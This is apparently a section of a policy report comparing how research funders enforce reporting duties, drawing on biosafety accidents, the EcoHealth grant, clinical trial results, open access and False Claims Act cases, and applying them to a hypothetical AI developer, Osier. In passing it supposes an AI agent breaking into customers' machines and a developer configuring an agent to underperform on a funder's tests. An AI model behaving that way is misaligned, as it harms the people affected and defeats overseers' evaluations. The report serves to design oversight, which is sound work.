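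Laboratories must report some accidents immediately, and those that handle more dangerous organisms must do so on less evidence of exposure. At biosafety level 2, the duty applies when a spill clearly exposes someone, while at levels 3 and 4 a potential exposure is enough. An AI funder could similarly ask for faster reports, on less evidence, from the recipients whose models have the most dangerous abilities.

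Laboratories do send in reports. The Intercept (2022) obtained more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents, including 18 years of incident reports that describe hundreds of accidents. In one, a graduate student at Washington University pricked her finger with a needle and caught chikungunya, a painful viral disease. In another, a ferret carrying the recreated 1918 influenza virus bit a researcher in New York, who went home to quarantine. But this count is a poor measure of compliance because it excludes accidents that laboratories did not report.

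The documents also show that scientists and safety officers varied widely in how seriously they took accidents. In 2013, the University of Wisconsin–Madison had two accidents with modified strains of H5N1 bird flu, a spill and a needle prick. The Intercept reports that the university had told NIH it considered home quarantine appropriate for all exotic influenza viruses. A university safety official said outside health experts had worried that a hospital quarantine would endanger medical staff. Because NIH knew the university's view on home quarantine, it could at least question that view.

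Rules can also differ on whether the same accident must be reported. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the federal programme for especially dangerous organisms doesn't require laboratories to report a spill at biosafety level 3 if it happens inside a safety cabinet or the worker is wearing the right protective equipment. NIH does require them to report such spills. A laboratory that knows only the first rule could break the second without intending to hide anything.

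The article attributes 79.3 per cent of the incidents it analysed to human error. If human error causes most accidents, whoever has to report one is often the person who caused it or that person's employer. They therefore have more to lose by reporting, and a form can't fix that. An engineer at Osier who gave the agent the wrong password would be in the same position.

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* now requires institutions to publish the minutes of all biosafety committee meetings held since 1 June 2025, which makes it somewhat easier for outsiders to follow what laboratories are doing. NIH's *Request for Comment* proposes a new biosafety policy that would replace the *NIH Guidelines* and include a standard template for incident reports.

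### EcoHealth Alliance

In May 2014 NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Wuhan researchers made chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different viruses, and tested how they grew.

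Five months later the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIAID asked EcoHealth in 2016 whether the pause covered its work. According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, EcoHealth thought the work highly unlikely to produce a dangerous virus. EcoHealth offered to stop the work and tell NIAID if any new virus grew faster than certain benchmarks.

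NIAID decided that the pause did not apply, but it wrote a limit into the award. If a chimeric virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it (an outcome duty) and send the data to NIAID (a process duty).

NIAID then mistakenly left the limit out of the fourth year's award. In the fifth year it restored the limit in a weaker form, which required EcoHealth to notify NIAID "immediately" but no longer required it to stop. The new limit also compared growth with wild strains instead of the parent strain.

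EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019 but arrived on 3 August 2021, after NIH had asked for it. NIH's reviewers concluded that one experiment had probably exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disagreed, and said it had already described the same experiment in its April 2018 report. NIH thought the two reports probably described different experiments, and asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have them and forwarded the request to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks.

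EcoHealth said the report was late because NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH checked the system's logs and found no lockout. EcoHealth had opened the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021, and could have filed the report on any of them. Its president, Peter Daszak, had written in an email that after NIH renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticised both NIH and EcoHealth. Department policy gave NIH 30 days to follow up on a late report, but the auditors found no sign that it did so for almost two years. During that time it gave EcoHealth two new grants, which totalled about $4.2 million by 2021. The auditors did not judge the science. They agreed with NIH that mentioning an experiment in an annual report does not count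 as immediate notice, but they found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give that notice.

*National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*, an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, recommended that NIH define "immediate" notification. That is the only recommendation the audit's web page still lists as open.

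HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years in January 2025. By then EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak, offered to accept an independent monitor and promised to do no more recombinant virus research. HHS decided these changes came too late to be genuine.

HHS based the debarment on the missing notice, the late report, the missing notebooks and EcoHealth's inaccurate statements. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025) presents the debarment alongside the claim that a laboratory incident most likely caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but HHS's decision does not depend on that claim. NIH told the inspector general that it did not believe either disputed experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

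The penalty was severe, but it came more than five years after the report was due. Someone at EcoHealth deciding in 2018 whether to call NIAID about a fast-growing virus had little reason to expect such a penalty. NIH also depended on EcoHealth for its information, and EcoHealth depended on the Wuhan institute, but their agreement lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth access to the institute's records. If Osier hires another company to train or test its agent, the funder should make sure the contract gives Osier access to that company's records.

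### Pathogen rules and orders for DNA

The rules on dangerous pathogen research have changed several times since that award. A 2017 framework let HHS review proposed research that might make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous. HHS relied on NIH to refer the proposals, and NIH referred none of EcoHealth's three grants. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern and called for replacing the oversight policy that the Biden administration had issued a year earlier.

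The order's enforcement terms are unusually strict. A recipient must agree in its award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue the recipient for fraud. A recipient that commits a violation can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, and the government may treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the whole institution. The order greatly increases the penalty for breaking the reporting rule, but does less to increase the chance that anyone will discover a breach.

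DNA synthesis has the same weakness. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a careful supplier checks each order against the sequences of dangerous organisms and confirms the customer's identity. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that attest to doing this, which is a form of self-certification. Signing an attestation takes little effort, while screening takes staff and delays orders, so a supplier that expects no inspection has a reason to screen less thoroughly.

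The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) would require every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that screen properly, and would create enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It doesn't specify these mechanisms. An agency could place disguised test orders that a competent screener should stop, and list the suppliers that pass. Grant recipients would then have to buy from listed suppliers, and a grants officer could check their invoices against the list.

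### Clinical trials

Clinical trials show that a funder can learn of a breach at once and still fail to get compliance. A 2007 US law requires the organisations that run certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the main data. NIH has also made reporting a condition of its funding for trials. Anyone can look up a trial's end date on the register and check whether its results have been posted.

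DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), checked all 4,209 trials legally required to report results by September 2019. Only 40.9 per cent had reported on time, and 63.8 per cent had reported at all. The rate of on-time reporting had stopped improving in July 2018. Trials run by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4 per cent.

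The US Food and Drug Administration could fine an organisation more than $10,000 for each day its trial results were overdue, so a 100-day delay could cost over $1 million. But DeVito and colleagues found no sign that regulators had enforced the law, and they think this probably explains the poor compliance. Although late reporting was nearly certain to be detected, the expected cost of ignoring the law was close to zero because there was almost no chance of a penalty.

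Weak enforcement does not fully explain compliance, because organisations facing the same unenforced penalties behaved very differently. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and almost 12 times as high for the organisations with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large companies have departments that file such reports. Small recipients of compute, like small trial sponsors, may miss deadlines because they lack such staff, and a reminder a month ahead would probably help them more than a threat.

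Compliance had been even lower before regulators clarified the law. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) found that 13.4 per cent of trials reported within a year. The figure was 17 per cent for industry-funded trials and 8.1 per cent for NIH-funded trials, according to MDedge. Anderson and colleagues had to guess which trials the law covered and included some that it didn't, so their results are hard to compare directly with those of the later study.

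In 2022 the HHS inspector general audited 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had reported results properly for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25. NIH took little action and kept giving new money to researchers whose earlier results were missing.

### Papers that must be free to read

Many funders of academic research require researchers to make their papers free to read, and some hold back money until they do. NIH delays the next instalment of a grant if papers from it are missing from a public archive, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, has threatened to withhold final payments.

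Larivière and Sugimoto compared 12 funders in *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (2018), using more than a million papers. About 90 per cent of the papers funded by NIH and the Wellcome Trust were free to read. About a quarter of those funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council were free to read. The council had a similar requirement but did not enforce it as NIH and Wellcome did.

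Money probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Medical researchers have had a well-known free archive for years, while social scientists often publish in journals and books with different customs. Still, NIH was far better at getting papers posted than at getting trial results reported. Posting a paper is easier than preparing trial results, but NIH was also willing to impose a small penalty for missing papers.

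An AI funder can do the same for test results. Suppose it withholds the last 50,000 of Osier's GPU-hours, worth $100,000, until the results arrive. If Osier skipped the tests to save their $20,000 cost, it would lose those GPU-hours, and the funder would know without an investigation. A penalty that small would not deter Osier from hiding incidents, which the funder is much less likely to detect.

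### False certification

The False Claims Act can raise both the penalty and the chance of detection. It applies when someone knowingly makes a false statement to get money or property from the US government, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus a fixed sum for each false claim. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

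Two universities have settled false-claims cases over cybersecurity. Both cases concerned purchasing contracts, but these paid for research and imposed duties similar to those in an AI award. In the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M to Resolve False Claims*, the government alleged that Penn State lacked required security controls under 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The university had admitted in its self-assessments that some controls were missing, but the government alleged that it gave false dates for fixing them and did not pursue its plans to do so.

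The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud* describes allegations that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research ran no anti-virus software until December 2021. In 2020, Georgia Tech had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 for its whole campus. According to the government, the campus had no single computer system, and the score was for a "fictitious" one.

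Neither university admitted wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. Georgia Tech told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the government had mischaracterised its commitment to cybersecurity (*Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations*, 2025). Penn State denied that its settlement was an admission of wrongdoing (*Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*).

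Employees exposed both cases. A former chief information officer of Penn State's research laboratory received $250,000, or 20 per cent of the settlement, and two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team shared $201,250, or 23 per cent. People inside could tell that a score of 98 was false, which a funder could not have done from the score alone. Relying on employees to report false claims may work less well for a company such as Osier, which might have five employees and no security officer.

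The Act also applies to grants. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced that Georgia Tech and its research corporation would pay $90,000 over allegations that they had failed to supervise staff closely enough to detect false claims to the National Science Foundation.

Osier's funder could use the Act by requiring the company to sign a statement each year that it has reported every incident it knows of. If Osier concealed a break-in, that statement would be false. If a court treated the whole $1 million award as the government's loss, Osier would face damages of up to $3 million. Even with a 10 per cent chance of detection, concealment would cost Osier $300,000 on average, which is more than reporting would cost.

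Osier might never owe the full sum. It could argue that the government got the agent it paid for and so lost nothing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) points out that Penn State's settlement mentions no restitution, and suggests that the government may have found it hard to prove damages without an actual security breach. According to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025), Georgia Tech paid far less than observers expected, three years after the employees sued. A court might also decide that GPU-hours are neither money nor property, in which case the Act would cover cash grants but not Osier's allocation.

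### Why funders seldom cut money off

The Federation of American Scientists memo reports that US agencies reclaim money for procedural faults but "almost never" withhold it when recipients fail to meet the substance of their grants. EcoHealth's case fits this description. The inspector general identified $89,171 in improper spending on items such as salaries and travel, and EcoHealth said it had paid the money back. An auditor can prove improper spending with a receipt, but NIH needed scientists to read reports and notebooks to prove that a virus grew too fast, and it could not get those records.

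Ending a grant can also go wrong legally. NIH ended EcoHealth's bat coronavirus grant in April 2020 "for convenience", a reason the rules did not recognise. Its letter did not explain how to appeal or give EcoHealth a chance to contest the decision. NIH had to reinstate the grant 11 weeks later, though it suspended the work the same day. Programme officers who remember this may well prefer to send another reminder rather than end a grant.

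The funder usually loses something too when it ends an award. If it ends Osier's award after 400,000 GPU-hours, it will have spent $800,000 on an unfinished agent. At a university, students and junior researchers could lose their jobs because their professor failed to file a report. The officials who end the award may also have to explain why they did not notice the problem earlier.

Many agencies also lack the staff or systems to follow up. NIH did not receive 81 of 109 required audit reports from foreign recipients, according to the title of an HHS Office of Inspector General audit, *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*. The office's earlier *NIH Did Not Consistently Meet Federal Single Audit Requirements for Extramural Grants* found that even when audits did arrive, NIH failed to follow up on their findings within the required six months. If an agency with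 a research budget above $30 billion struggles to collect required reports, a new compute programme with a handful of staff should limit how many it asks for.

An agency that overlooks missing test reports may also lose the ability to sue over later ones under the False Claims Act. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement violates the Act only if it is material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency regularly pays recipients that it knows are breaking a requirement, a court will treat that as strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A clause declaring compliance material, as in the 2025 order on pathogen research, helps the government's case but probably would not outweigh years of ignoring breaches.

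Small automatic penalties avoid several of these problems. Withholding the last tenth of a project's compute hours leaves most of the work intact, so the funder doesn't have to decide whether to ruin the project. It doesn't have to investigate either, because it only needs to check whether the test results have arrived. Funders can then reserve larger penalties for deliberate concealment, where they are easier to justify.

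### What a cluster's logs can prove

AI funders have an advantage over most research funders because a public cluster records how its users spend their time. These records are much more useful for checking compliance with some duties than with others.

| Osier's duty | What the funder can check | What it can't easily check | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send in test results | Whether they arrived on time | Whether they are honest | Clinical trials |
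| Run the tests properly | When the tests ran on the cluster and how much computing they used | Whether Osier set up the agent to do its best | Cybersecurity scores |
| Report incidents after release | Complaints from people the agent has harmed | What the agent did on customers' machines | Laboratory accidents |

The results on late trials and missing papers apply well to the first duty, because deadlines work the same way in any field. A funder that enforces a deadline every time and at low cost should get better compliance than one with a huge fine that it never imposes.

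For the second duty, the logs help the funder check Osier's claims. If the funder's tests normally take 500 GPU-hours and Osier's took 20, someone should ask why. But the logs would not show whether the agent was badly configured, so the funder would still have to rerun some tests or rely on an employee to speak up, as the Defense Department did with Georgia Tech.

The logs are almost useless once the agent leaves the cluster. Osier will sell it to customers who run it on their own or rented machines, and the funder has no records from those. NIH had a similar problem with EcoHealth. Its own system's logs let it disprove the claim about a lockout within days of looking, but it could not see what had happened in a laboratory in Wuhan.

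Victims will notice some break-ins, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but they may not be able to tell whose agent was responsible, because that usually takes the developer's own records. The award should therefore give the funder the right to inspect the activity logs that Osier has to keep, and the funder should make random checks without waiting for a complaint.

A fairly small number of inspections could be enough to make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it. Suppose 40 companies hold awards like Osier's, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being caught through complaints or employees. If the funder inspects five of them a year and an inspection always uncovers a hidden incident, the chance of detection rises to just over 21 per cent, which is high enough. If inspections uncover only half of the hidden incidents, the funder needs to inspect nine companies a year. In both cases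 the funder must also impose the penalty, and this is the step at which funders of medical research have most often failed.
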